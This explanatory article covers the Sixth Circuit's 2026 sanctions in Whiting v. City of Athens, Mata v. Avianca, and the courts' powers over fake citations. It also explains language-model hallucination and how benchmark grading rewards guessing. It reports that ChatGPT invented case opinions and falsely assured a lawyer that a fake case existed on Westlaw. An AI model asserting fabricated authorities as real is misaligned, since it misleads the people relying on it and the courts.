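# Whiting v. City of Athens: the Sixth Circuit's $15,000 fines for fake citations, and how other courts have punished them

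## Legal citations, language models and the powers of courts

*Whiting v. City of Athens* is a ruling of 13 March 2026 by the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, which hears appeals from the federal trial courts of Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The court punished two Tennessee lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, for briefs that contained more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact. It fined each lawyer $15,000 and ordered them to pay jointly their opponents' legal fees for the appeals and double costs. The judges asked the lawyers whether they had used generative AI to write the briefs, but neither answered. The legal news site LawNext pointed out that the court never found that they had, although many reports treat the ruling as a case about AI.

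In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John K. Bush (2026) used the term "fake citation" broadly, to mean a reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist, or to a real case that plainly does not say what the lawyer claims. He did not count typos or sloppy references. A sanction is a penalty that a court imposes for misconduct in a case, such as a fine or an order to pay the other side's fees.

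### Reading and checking a citation

American lawyers argue largely from earlier decisions, so a brief, the written argument that a party files, cites a case for each point of law. One citation in the Whiting briefs reads "Jones v. Hamilton Cnty., 29 F.4th 647, 655 (6th Cir. 2022)". The names identify the two sides. "F.4th" means the fourth series of the Federal Reporter, the set of volumes that prints decisions of the federal appeals courts; other reporters cover the Supreme Court ("U.S.") and the federal trial courts ("F. Supp."). The decision should begin on page 647 of volume 29, and the relevant passage should be on page 655. The parentheses give the court and the year.

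The citation here was wrong. Bush found that page 647 belongs to an unfair competition case and page 655 to an appeal from a guilty plea, both from the Tenth Circuit, which sits in Denver. The Sixth Circuit did decide a case named Jones v. Hamilton County, but that was in 2023, and the decision does not appear in the Federal Reporter.

Many decisions never appear in a printed reporter. Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law, assign these decisions their own numbers. The real Jones decision is cited as "No. 23-3002, 2023 WL 7391704", which gives the court's docket number, the year, the abbreviation for Westlaw and a serial number. A star before a page number, as in "at *3", marks a page of the database version.

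A lawyer checks a citation by entering it in a database and confirming that a decision with that name, court and date comes up. The Whiting briefs cited a 2024 Sixth Circuit decision, "Berg v. Knox Cnty.", by a Westlaw number that matches no document. The judges also searched their own archive and did not find it. They found three trial court decisions with nearly the same name, but none addressed the point at issue, when a judge must step aside from a case. A search by name alone can therefore seem to confirm a fake citation.

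Once the decision is open, the lawyer searches it for any words that the brief puts in quotation marks. The briefs attributed a sentence to *Morgan v. Church's Fried Chicken*, a real 1987 Sixth Circuit decision, that does not appear in it. The lawyer then reads the decision to see whether it supports the point, which takes longer. The briefs cited *United Student Aid Funds v. Espinosa*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision, to show that a trial court had violated Whiting's rights by setting short deadlines and denying access to its electronic filing system. *Espinosa* concerned a creditor who had not received proper notice in a bankruptcy. A computer can confirm that a case exists and search it for a quotation in seconds, but someone has to read the case with the argument in mind to find a mismatch like the one with *Espinosa*.

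### Why a language model can cite a case that does not exist

Lawyers made false citations before chatbots existed, through carelessness or dishonesty. Language models added a new source of them, hallucination, in which a model presents false content as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, traces hallucinations to two stages of training.

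In pretraining, the first stage, developers fit a model to a vast body of text so that it assigns high probability to wording that resembles the text. Legal citations have a rigid form: two names with "v." between them, a volume number, the abbreviation for a reporter, a page number, and a court that suits the reporter. A model trained on many citations learns this form well. But no pattern links the names to the numbers, so the model can match them correctly only if its training text contained the pairing, preferably often. When a user asks for a case, the model continues with the kind of text that usually follows such a request. If training has not made one real case much more likely than the alternatives, the probability spreads over many plausible names and numbers, and the model outputs one of the combinations. It does not look anything up unless someone has connected it to a database.

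Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question similar to a request for a legal citation. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a credible title and a year, but all the titles and years were wrong.

Their mathematical argument starts from an easier task than writing: sorting statements into valid and invalid. Suppose a model's probabilities serve to sort a pile that is half valid statements and half random errors, and let *m* be the share that it sorts wrongly. The paper proves that the model's own rate of false output is at least

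2*m* − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ,

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies in the text. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero. The fraction in the middle is tiny whenever there are many ways to be wrong; a birthday has 364 wrong answers for each right one, and a volume and page number have far more. What remains is about twice the sorting error, and for arbitrary facts that the training text does not contain, sorting is little better than a coin toss.

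Another result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since many documents repeat it. By the same logic, models should be more likely to make mistakes about an obscure trial court ruling than about a famous Supreme Court case.

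The second stage, post-training, is meant to turn this text predictor into a reliable assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against that. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so a developer who tunes for high scores ends up with a model that guesses. Of the ten prominent tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose that tests state a penalty for wrong answers in advance. If each error lost nine points, answering would raise a model's average score only when it was more than 90% likely to be right.

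Human ratings can also encourage models to invent answers. Developers often tune models on these ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how raters tend to prefer fluent, confident answers to hesitant ones, so a plausible invention can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Researchers disagree on whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses the OpenAI account alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible input. Kalai and colleagues respond that a model can avoid false answers if it may decline to give one. A system could, for example, reply from a fixed list of known facts and otherwise say "I don't know", though it would be of limited use. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* also cites evidence that larger models carry usable internal signals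 of their own uncertainty.

Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, covers factual knowledge in six fields, including law. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the test has 3,000 questions with open answers, which models must answer without tools such as web search. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, whether wrong, partial or withheld. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, not that half of all its answers were false.

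On 17 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). About three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 50% each, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and its Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. All of these are among their makers' strongest models, so ability alone can hardly explain the gap. The gap fits the view that whether a model guesses or declines to answer depends heavily on how its developers train it.

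A low rate can mean that a model leaves many questions unanswered, and a knowledgeable model can still give more wrong answers than a cautious one. Gemini 4 Argon, with a rate of 4%, answered about 48% of the questions correctly and roughly 2% incorrectly, and left most of the rest unanswered. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly, the best result of any model, but its net score of 67 (right answers minus wrong ones) implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly.

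These figures cannot be used to estimate what share of a brief's citations will be fake, because the test covers many kinds of factual questions and allows no searching. Legal research products that draw on real case databases have an advantage, but they also make mistakes. The errors in *United States v. Farris* came from a legal research product. Asking a chatbot to support a weak argument can also raise the risk, because its training text is less likely to contain a suitable case. In a footnote, Bush quoted a bankruptcy court's observation that hallucinations are more likely when little or no authority supports the lawyer's point.

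### The rules and powers that courts use

Every lawyer has a professional duty of candor, which means not misleading the courts about the law or the facts. New York's version, which Judge P. Kevin Castel set out in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, forbids a lawyer from knowingly making a false statement to a court and requires the lawyer to correct any earlier false statement of material fact or law. A lawyer who breaches the duty can face professional discipline, such as censure or suspension, separately from any penalty within the case.

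A judge who suspects misconduct often begins with a show cause order, which tells a lawyer or party to explain why the court should not sanction them. The order gives them notice of the accusation and a chance to answer it. In the Mata case, Castel (2023), in *Order to Show Cause*, listed the suspected misconduct (citing non-existent cases, filing copies of non-existent opinions and using a false notarization), named the rules he might apply and set a hearing date.

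Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies in federal trial courts, anyone who signs a filing vouches for its facts and legal arguments after a reasonable inquiry. Those arguments must rest on existing law or on serious reasons for changing it. A judge may respond to a violation with a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine or, if the other side has asked for it, an order to pay that side's legal fees, but the penalty must be no harsher than deterrence requires.

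Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure lets an appeals court respond to a frivolous appeal by awarding damages, which can include legal fees, and single or double costs to the party defending the earlier judgment. "Costs" means items such as printing and transcript charges. Bush noted that an appeal can be frivolous under the rule even if the lawyer meant no wrong.

Section 1927 of title 28 of the US Code lets courts make lawyers personally pay the extra costs and fees they cause by multiplying proceedings "unreasonably and vexatiously". Congress aimed it at needless litigation and delay. Castel declined to use it in Mata because, although the fake cases had done several kinds of harm, he did not think they had caused delay.

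Inherent authority is a court's power to punish abuse of its own proceedings without relying on a rule or statute. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991) that this power is broad, but told judges to use it with restraint. The Sixth Circuit requires bad faith, or conduct that amounts to bad faith, to use it. In *Whiting*, the Sixth Circuit relied on both its inherent authority and Rule 38, which does not provide for fines.

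### Mata v. Avianca

The line of cases that leads to Whiting began with a lawsuit Roberto Mata filed against the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal trial court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyers needed legal authority for the argument that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that limit.

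Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practiced only in state courts and could not appear in the federal one, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filings. Their firm's research service, Fastcase, gave limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for "a super search engine". He first asked it to argue that the bankruptcy had suspended the time limit, and it produced general statements supporting that argument but cited no cases. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and "show me more cases", and it produced summaries and excerpts of decisions that did not exist.

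LoDuca filed the result on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of them, and named seven. Neither Schwartz nor LoDuca withdrew the filing. The judge could not find the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got more time by falsely stating that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On 25 April LoDuca swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared, with purported excerpts from the decisions.

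Six of these opinions were fake. The most elaborate, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", carried the citation 925 F.3d 1339 and listed three real judges as its panel, one of whom sits on a different appeals court. That part of the volume contains *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of the appeals court in Washington, and the docket number belonged to another case. The opinion began with a claim over one man's death, then turned into another man's complaint about losing his seat on an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another fake opinion, "Petersen v. Iran Air", cited itself as precedent.

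Schwartz had been unable to find the full text of Varghese. At some point he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and the reply was that it was, and that it was on both Westlaw and LexisNexis. He did not acknowledge to the court that the cases were bogus and had come from the chatbot until 25 May, after the first show cause order. He then described ChatGPT as a supplement to his research, but conceded at the hearing on 8 June that it had been his research.

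In his ruling of 22 June 2023, Castel faulted the lawyers for failing to check the AI tool's output and then standing by it, though he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. Because he had raised sanctions himself, the law of his circuit allowed him to impose them only if he found subjective bad faith, not mere carelessness. He found bad faith because the lawyers had avoided learning the truth and had made false statements to the court. LoDuca had sworn to papers without making any inquiry, and Schwartz had kept silent despite having strong reason to think that the Varghese case did not exist. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had come clean in March or April.

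Castel ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay a single penalty of $5,000 and to send the ruling to Mata and to each judge whom the invented opinions named as author. Avianca had not asked for its legal fees, and he did not award any. He took into account that the lawyers had clean records, had shown sincere remorse and had already suffered a great deal of publicity.

Castel also listed the harms that fake opinions do. The other side spends time and money exposing them, and the court loses time it needs for other cases. The client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. Fake opinions can damage the reputations of judges and courts falsely named as their authors, and of parties to whom they attribute invented conduct. They also make people more cynical about lawyers and courts. Once in circulation, invented cases can spread by accident. The lawyers' own counsel listed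 three of them in the table of authorities in the first version of their brief against sanctions before catching the mistake. Finally, Castel worried that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. Bush repeated that warning in Whiting nearly three years later.

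## The Athens fireworks lawsuits and the lawyers' earlier discipline

The Sixth Circuit issued two opinions in the Whiting appeals on 13 March 2026. In one, it punished Irion and Egli for their briefs. In the other, it decided the appeals, in which Whiting and Irion mainly sought to overturn the legal fees a trial judge had awarded to the city and the officials Glenn Whiting had sued. Neither the fee awards nor Irion's August 2025 suspension from a federal trial court was a punishment for fake citations.

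### Three lawsuits

The dispute began at the fireworks show that the city of Athens, Tennessee, puts on every Fourth of July, as Bush recounted in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn* (2026), the companion opinion. In 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the city admitted only its employees and their families. Whiting went in protest, with a camera. Judge Travis McDonough (2024), in *Whiting v. City of Athens et al*, quoted him as saying he filmed so that the excluded public would know what city employees were doing in the closed park. When he filmed children, several employees asked him to stop. Whiting alleged that someone accused him of being a pedophile. An officer told him that causing a disturbance was illegal and that he would have to leave if he continued.

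In January 2023 Whiting, represented by Irion, sued thirty-three defendants, including the city. He claimed defamation, other civil wrongs and First Amendment retaliation, which is when officials punish someone for protected speech or for going to court.

In March 2023 Whiting complained at a city council meeting about the progress of settlement talks. Mayor Steve Sherlin replied that there was "more than one side to the story", accused him of "twisting the truth" and said that Whiting had rejected terms and asked for too much money. City officials also blamed Whiting on Facebook, and the argument resumed at the April meeting. In May the local ABC station reported that the city had cancelled its 2023 fireworks show because of a man's pending lawsuit. According to Whiting, the station got this from Mike Keith, the interim city manager. People in Athens urged Whiting to drop his case so that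 the show could go ahead. Instead, he filed two more suits on 22 June, one over the cancellation and one over the officials' remarks about the settlement talks.

McDonough heard all three cases and ruled for the defendants each time. He resolved the first by summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. He dismissed the other two because the facts Whiting alleged, even if true, did not amount to a valid claim.

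| Subject of the suit | Trial court number | Appeal number | Lawyer on the appeal brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 show | 23-cv-2 | 25-5424 | Egli |
| The cancelled 2023 show | 23-cv-220 | 24-5918 | Irion |
| The council meetings and Facebook posts | 23-cv-221 | 24-5919 | Irion |

In the appeal Egli handled, Irion was a client alongside Whiting, because McDonough had ordered Irion to pay part of the fees himself.

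The dismissals of the lawsuits were no longer open to review when the Sixth Circuit ruled, so the City of Athens (2026) was not quite right when it announced three days later that the court had affirmed them. In October 2024, the Sixth Circuit had thrown out an earlier appeal over the 2022 show after Whiting failed to pursue it. It had upheld the dismissal of the second suit in July 2024. In the third, Whiting's notice of appeal listed only the fee order. The court therefore had only the fee orders and McDonough's refusal to step aside from the cases left to review. Bush considered the strength of Whiting's claims only to decide whether they had been frivolous.

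### The fee awards

McDonough relied on three statutes. Under 42 U.S.C. § 1988, the winner of a civil rights suit can recover legal fees, but a winning defendant can do so only if the suit was frivolous, unreasonable or without foundation. Section 1927 makes the lawyer personally responsible for the cost. A Tennessee statute gives fees to local government employees who defeat a claim against them as individuals, even if the claim was not frivolous.

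In the suit over the cancelled show, McDonough ordered Irion on 24 September 2024 to pay $19,739.80 for 86.2 hours of work by the defendants' two lawyers at $229 an hour, a rate he considered relatively low. He held that Irion knew the claims had no merit. Irion had cited only two precedents on how serious an official's action must be to count as retaliation, and had left out the parts that hurt his case. Irion quoted a statement from *Wurzelbacher v. Jones-Kelley* that the injury "need not be great". The rest of that sentence is a warning that allowing a claim for every minor harassment could trivialize the First Amendment, and the judge in that case had ruled against the plaintiff for alleging no concrete harm. The quotation was genuine, but McDonough objected that anyone who had read the two cases would have seen that Whiting's claims were frivolous.

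The order also cited the real *Jones v. Hamilton County* by its correct database number. The Whiting briefs got the citation wrong even though a lawyer appealing that order had the correct one in front of him.

McDonough awarded $21,846.60 in the suit over the council meetings. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, et al*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee's order on the 2022 show, he granted three defendants' fee requests in full and the others' request in part. He also granted a motion for Rule 11 sanctions. Section 1988 does not cover the cost of defending state-law claims, so he cut each defendant's award by 60% to account for work that served both state and federal claims.

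McDonough noted that a federal court in western Tennessee had already sanctioned Irion under section 1927 in 2012, and that a Tennessee state court had recently sanctioned him too. He considered this history relevant to whether Irion had acted in bad faith and to what it would take to deter him.

### Why the Sixth Circuit upheld the awards

Bush put the most weight on the pattern of litigation. The city said in its brief that Whiting had filed fourteen suits in five years; in 2023 the defendants had counted nine since 2020. Bush wrote that the individual failings might not have justified sanctions in isolation, but together they looked to him like a campaign to drain the city's resources and harass its staff. He added that taxpayers bear the cost when a city has to defend frivolous suits.

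The defamation claim against Mayor Sherlin rested mostly on opinions, which are not defamatory in Tennessee. Two privileges also protected his remarks, one for statements about legal proceedings and one for statements that legislators make in the course of their work. Bush held that brief research would have turned up *Issa v. Benson*, a 2013 decision of the Tennessee Court of Appeals. In that case, a man threatened to sue a city council, and a councilman responded by accusing him of bribery. The court held that either privilege alone defeated the man's defamation claim. The councilman's accusation was much worse than anything Sherlin said. In answering the motion to dismiss, Irion had conceded that the court should recognize the officials' immunity. Bush wrote that Irion should then have withdrawn the suit.

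The retaliation claims failed largely because Whiting could not point to an official act serious enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking or suing. Some defendants had only asked him to stop filming at the 2022 show. Others had not been there, and Irion kept them in the case long after that was clear. Whiting's own recordings contradicted many of his allegations, so his lawyers had either not watched them or had sued regardless. The claim over the cancelled show concerned Keith's answer to a reporter's question. Bush called the claim over the council meetings the most frivolous, because Sherlin was entitled to answer criticism and Whiting had kept suing anyway.

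Irion and Whiting also objected to how McDonough had imposed the section 1927 award. They argued that Whiting had no lawyer at the time, that nobody had shown bad faith and that there had been no show cause order. Bush answered that only Irion had to pay under section 1927, that the statute does not require bad faith, and that the defendants had openly asked for the sanction. He found the section 1988 award "unassailable" and upheld the Tennessee award because Keith and Sherlin had won, which was all the state law required.

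### Irion's suspension

Egli's disciplinary record included a public censure (a published reprimand) in 2017. Irion's was more serious. McDonough suspended him, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the suspension. Irion (2026) reproduced both decisions in *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, his request for review by the US Supreme Court.

The trouble started with an older case, which Irion filed in February 2020. He sued the city and its officials on behalf of Whiting and a family trust, ARD Property Management, which owned a building at 213 Pope Avenue in Athens. The plaintiffs claimed that the city had condemned the building because Whiting criticized officials. Whiting could recover the cost of repairs only if he was a trustee or beneficiary of the trust.

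Irion's account of that role kept changing. In the complaint he called Whiting an "executor", a word that does not appear in the trust documents. A year later he called Whiting a beneficiary. On the afternoon of 20 September 2021 he emailed Whiting a declaration to sign, which stated that Whiting had been a trustee since his mother-in-law's death in 2015. At 11:56 that night he filed a brief that said the same and scolded the defendants for not reading the documents. The documents named Whiting only as a possible successor, and he could not become a trustee unless the board acted. McDonough relied in part on the declaration in letting Whiting's claim go to trial. Whiting read the documents on the witness stand, for what he said was the first time, and admitted that they did not make him a trustee. McDonough then ruled against him on compensation for the building.

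The other misconduct took place in the suit over the 2022 fireworks. In early 2024 Irion asked to withdraw, citing his health and McDonough's alleged bias, and told the court that Whiting would continue without a lawyer. McDonough granted the request on 13 February. Six days later Irion was editing a filing for Whiting. In April he drafted Whiting's response to the defendants' motions for summary judgment and told him that "it needs to be in your words". Ghostwriting of this kind can mislead a court, because judges read filings by people without lawyers more leniently, and it lets the lawyer avoid the responsibility that comes with signing.

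Some defendants noticed that the vocabulary, tone and point of view changed within the response. On 9 May McDonough ordered Whiting and Irion to preserve their drafts. On 20 May Irion, who had emailed Whiting the final edit three weeks earlier, told the Sixth Circuit that, for all he knew, Whiting had copied from old documents.

McDonough opened disciplinary proceedings with a show cause order in August 2024 and appointed a private lawyer, Lance Pope, to investigate and prosecute. Irion then stated under penalty of perjury that he had begun the response in 2023, before he withdrew, to answer a motion by a defendant, Jameson Sliger, but Sliger did not file that motion until 25 March 2024. The emails that Whiting and Irion eventually handed over showed when Irion had really written the drafts.

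McDonough did not find that Irion had lied in the 2020 case. He thought the evidence could support that finding, but some of it pointed to incompetence. Irion had used the wrong name for the trust for nearly a year and a half, though the right one was in bold type on the first page of the trust documents. McDonough therefore found that Irion had failed to investigate. He cited *Mata v. Avianca* to explain that a lawyer who relies on a document vouches for having read it, though the unread papers here were the trust's own. He did find that Irion had knowingly made one false statement about the trust. In a 2023 motion asking McDonough to step aside, Irion wrote that under the trust documents Whiting "would become a trustee" when an existing trustee died, although the trial had already shown that this was wrong. McDonough also found that Irion had deceived the court about his withdrawal and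 had ghostwritten two of the filings.

In August 2025 McDonough suspended Irion from practice in the Eastern District of Tennessee for five years, followed by two years of probation. He ordered Irion to pay the costs of the proceedings, take twelve hours of ethics training and write letters of apology to fifteen defendants and lawyers. McDonough considered Irion's conduct worse than that of two other lawyers. The same court had suspended one for two years for ghostwriting bankruptcy forms. The other had received the same five-year suspension and probation for threatening to abandon a client and disobeying a judge.

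### The appeal and the Supreme Court petition

A different panel of the Sixth Circuit upheld the suspension on 29 April 2026, in an opinion by Judge Raymond Kethledge. On 28 July Irion asked the Supreme Court to take the case (No. 26-168).

Irion's central claim is that the disciplinary case was retaliation. He wrote that before it began, he had accused McDonough of steering lawsuits to himself and other chosen judges to protect local governments. He put the chance that the assignments in his two earlier cases were random at less than 1 in 500. He also alleged that McDonough had removed the first versions of the show cause order from the court's records, destroying evidence of when the judge had started the case. Kethledge answered that attacking a judge does not by itself disqualify the judge, and that these accusations were far from the extreme personal abuse that has done so in the past.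 He wrote that even if the facts were as Irion described them, they were consistent with the court's established procedures, which include giving related cases to the same judge. That is how McDonough came to hear all three fireworks suits. Irion objects that under 28 U.S.C. § 144 a judge may not rule on whether such accusations are true. On Kethledge's reading, the judge did not need to, because he could take them as true and still find no reason to step aside.

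Irion also argues that the proceedings denied him due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure, partly because McDonough brought the accusations and then decided whether they were true. Kethledge relied on *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), in which the Supreme Court held that one tribunal may both investigate and judge. He added that McDonough had shown an open mind by dropping some of his initial allegations and finding others unproven. Irion replies that *Withrow* concerned a body with several members, only some of whom had investigated. This is probably his best point, because a single judge has no colleagues to outvote him. McDonough's local rules also allowed him to appoint another judge to recommend an outcome, but he did not.

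Irion's complaint about the charges is weaker. McDonough amended them in April 2025, after Irion had testified and handed over documents. Irion relies on *In re Ruffalo* (1968), in which the Supreme Court condemned adding charges based on the accused lawyer's own testimony. Kethledge held that an amendment is unlawful only if it harms the defense, and that Irion had not explained how this one did. The first order plainly accused Irion of filing a false declaration about the trust, though he maintains that it contained no factual allegations. It was more tentative about ghostwriting, stating that Whiting's response "appear[s] to have been drafted by Mr. Irion". The only authority it cited on that subject was a Tennessee ethics opinion that the state board has withdrawn. Irion says the board withdrew it years before the order, while McDonough wrote that this happened during the disciplinary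 case.

Irion also argues that both courts ignored evidence in his favor. He says the minutes of a July 2021 trust meeting allowed him to change the trust documents as he saw fit, so he had no motive to lie about them. The minutes list Whiting as a trustee and approve what he and Irion had done in the lawsuit, but they record no appointment and do not mention changing the documents. They also do not rebut Kethledge's reason for upholding the finding of a falsehood, which was that Irion had told the court the documents provided for Whiting to become a trustee, when they left the board free to fill the vacancy or not.

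## What was false in the briefs

Bush ended the sanctions opinion with an appendix of 27 entries, each listing a fault and the page of the filing where he found it. Twenty-five concern the five briefs that Irion and Egli filed in the three appeals, and two concern the lawyers' replies to the show cause order.

Bush left out typos and sloppy citations, following a 2025 trial court decision in Indiana in which the judge reasoned that such mistakes could come from careless drafting. He called his total conservative and wrote that a looser standard would have turned up "far more" errors. He noted some smaller errors in the entries without counting them. Egli, for instance, reversed the names in *Espinosa* and placed section 1927 in title 42 of the US Code instead of title 28. When the same false quotation appeared in two briefs, Bush counted it twice.

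He arranged the 25 entries by brief, but the table groups them by type of fault. It counts an entry with several faults once, under the fault a checker would find first.

| Type of error | Egli's brief | Irion's four briefs | Total | Subject of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority that does not exist | 2 | 0 | 2 | *Berg v. Knox County*; Tennessee Code § 29-12-119 |
| Wrong reference for a real case | 1 | 0 | 1 | *Jones v. Hamilton County* |
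| Invented quotation from a real case | 1 | 9 | 10 | *Adcock-Ladd* (6), *Morgan* (2), *Fox v. Vice*, *Continental Vending* |
| Real case misdescribed | 1 | 4 | 5 | *Espinosa*, *Alvarez*, *Lindke v. Freed* (2), *Kent State* |
| Misstatement of the record or of a brief | 1 | 6 | 7 | Trial court documents (3), quotations from appeal briefs (4) |
| Total | 6 | 19 | 25 | |

Only two of the 25 entries in the appendix concern an authority that does not exist. One is a section of a statute, and the other is *Berg*, the only case the judges could not match to a real decision, although Bush wrote that the briefs cited "non-existent cases". The most common fault, with ten entries, is attributing an invented quotation to a real case. Six of those ten are for one sentence attributed to *Adcock-Ladd* and two are for one sentence attributed to *Morgan*, so counting each sentence once would reduce the 25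 entries to 19.

The lawyers' errors also differ. Irion's briefs account for more than three times as many entries as Egli's, but all three citations to nonexistent cases are in Egli's brief.

### References that lead nowhere

Egli cited "Jones v. Hamilton Cnty., 29 F.4th 647" on three pages. The cited pages contain two unrelated Tenth Circuit cases, but a search by name turns up the real *Jones* decision of November 2023.

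Egli gave the wrong reference for the Sixth Circuit's *Jones v. Hamilton County, Ohio* (2023). The real decision supports Egli's main point, that appeals judges review section 1927 sanctions for abuse of discretion, so a hurried checker might correct only the reference. Under that standard, appeals judges leave a sanction in place unless the trial judge got the law wrong or made a clear error. But on page 20, Egli also relied on *Jones* for the claim that section 1927 does not apply to people who represent themselves. The court had not held that. The appellant was a lawyer representing herself, and the court upheld sanctions under section 1927. McDonough's order on the 2022 show, which Egli was appealing, gave the correct reference.

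Egli cited "Berg v. Knox Cnty., TN, 2024 WL 2012345" for the rule that a judge must step aside when comments made outside the courtroom show bias. A checker trying to correct the reference would find no decision that matched it. The reference looks complete, with a date (12 March 2024) and a page number, though a serial number ending in 12345 might have raised suspicion. Whiting's own brief was the only source Bush found on Westlaw that cited a Sixth Circuit decision of that name.

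Egli cited section 29-12-119 of the Tennessee Code in the part of his brief about dividing legal fees between federal and state claims. Justia's *Creditors' Bills* (2025), an online copy of title 29, chapter 12 of the code, lists nine sections, ending at 29-12-109. They deal with matters such as fraudulent transfers of property.

Two real Tennessee fee statutes have numbers similar to the one Egli cited. Section 29-20-113, which several defendants had invoked in this suit, covers fees for local government employees. Section 20-12-119, the subject of the Tennessee Supreme Court's *Mindy Donovan v. Joshua R. Hastings*, provides for fees after a judge dismisses a claim, and it differs from Egli's number by one digit. Egli may have mistyped one of them or mixed the two up. If so, this entry is arguably the kind of slip Bush meant to leave out.

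### Invented quotations

All four of Irion's briefs quote *Adcock-Ladd v. Secretary of the Treasury*, a Sixth Circuit decision from 2000, as stating that "the mere fact that a plaintiff did not prevail" does not make a claim frivolous. The quotation does not appear in *Adcock-Ladd*, which is about whether to base legal fees on the plaintiff's home market or the defendant's. Each opening brief uses the quotation once, and each reply brief uses it twice.

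The point itself is sound, since the Supreme Court warned trial judges in *Christiansburg Garment v. EEOC* (1978) not to conclude that a suit was unreasonable merely because the plaintiff lost. McDonough quoted that warning in his order on the 2022 show, and Irion was appealing that order, so Irion could have cited a real case. In the reply briefs, he also cited *Adcock-Ladd* and *Fox v. Vice*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision, for statements about how the test for a frivolous claim differs from the test for winning an appeal. Bush found that neither case supported those statements.

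The *Morgan* quotation, which Irion used in both opening briefs, also states an ordinary rule. A trial judge deciding a motion to dismiss must accept the facts alleged in the complaint as true and read them in the plaintiff's favor.

Egli attributed three quotations to *Fox* that are not in the decision. *Fox* explains how to divide fees when only some of a plaintiff's claims are frivolous. According to Egli, the Supreme Court limited an award to the hours "reasonably expended" on the frivolous claim, allowed "a percentage reduction" and ruled out "attorney conjecture" about how to split the bill. The real decision lets a defendant recover only the fees it would not have paid but for the frivolous claim. The Court also told judges to aim for "rough justice" and let them use estimates. The first two invented phrases are fairly close to the law, but the third makes *Fox* sound stricter than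 it is. McDonough had quoted the passage about estimates in the order under appeal.

Irion attributed a long quotation to *In re Continental Vending Machine Corp.*, a 1976 decision of the federal appeals court in New York. The quotation said that a judge who has been a material witness in a case must not preside over it, because the judge would have to assess the truth of their own testimony. Bush agreed that the decision supports this point but found that the quoted words are not in it. The passage reads like an editor's summary in a legal encyclopedia or an annotated code, so Irion may have copied someone else's description and presented it as the court's words. A lawyer who checked only whether the case existed and supported the argument would have missed the mistake.

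### Real cases misdescribed

In his brief on the council meetings and Facebook posts, Irion called it "well settled" that the First Amendment does not protect knowingly false statements of fact. He cited page 721 of *United States v. Alvarez*, which he spelled "Alverez", a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The case is real, and he gave the correct volume and year, but the main opinion rejects the idea that false speech is presumptively unprotected, in a passage that begins on the page he cited. Irion could accurately have written that the law punishes certain kinds of false speech, such as fraud and defamation. He needed a broader rule because he was arguing that Mayor Sherlin had told falsehoods about the settlement talks.

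Irion also misstated the outcome of *Kent State University v. Lexington Insurance* (2013) in the same brief. The Sixth Circuit had upheld an award of legal fees in that case and rejected the argument that poor paperwork should rule out any award. Irion said the court had affirmed a denial of fees because the winning side had offered only bare affidavits.

Two more entries concern *Lindke v. Freed*, a case about when a public official who blocks someone on social media is acting for the government. Irion claimed that the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Lindke* had overruled McDonough's analysis of legislative immunity, and that the Sixth Circuit had earlier said that analysis was unclear for social media posts. Neither court addressed legislative immunity in *Lindke*. A search for related cases could easily turn up *Lindke*, since it and Whiting's suit both involve officials and social media,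 but its opening pages make clear that it concerns a different question.

### Misstatements of the record and the briefs

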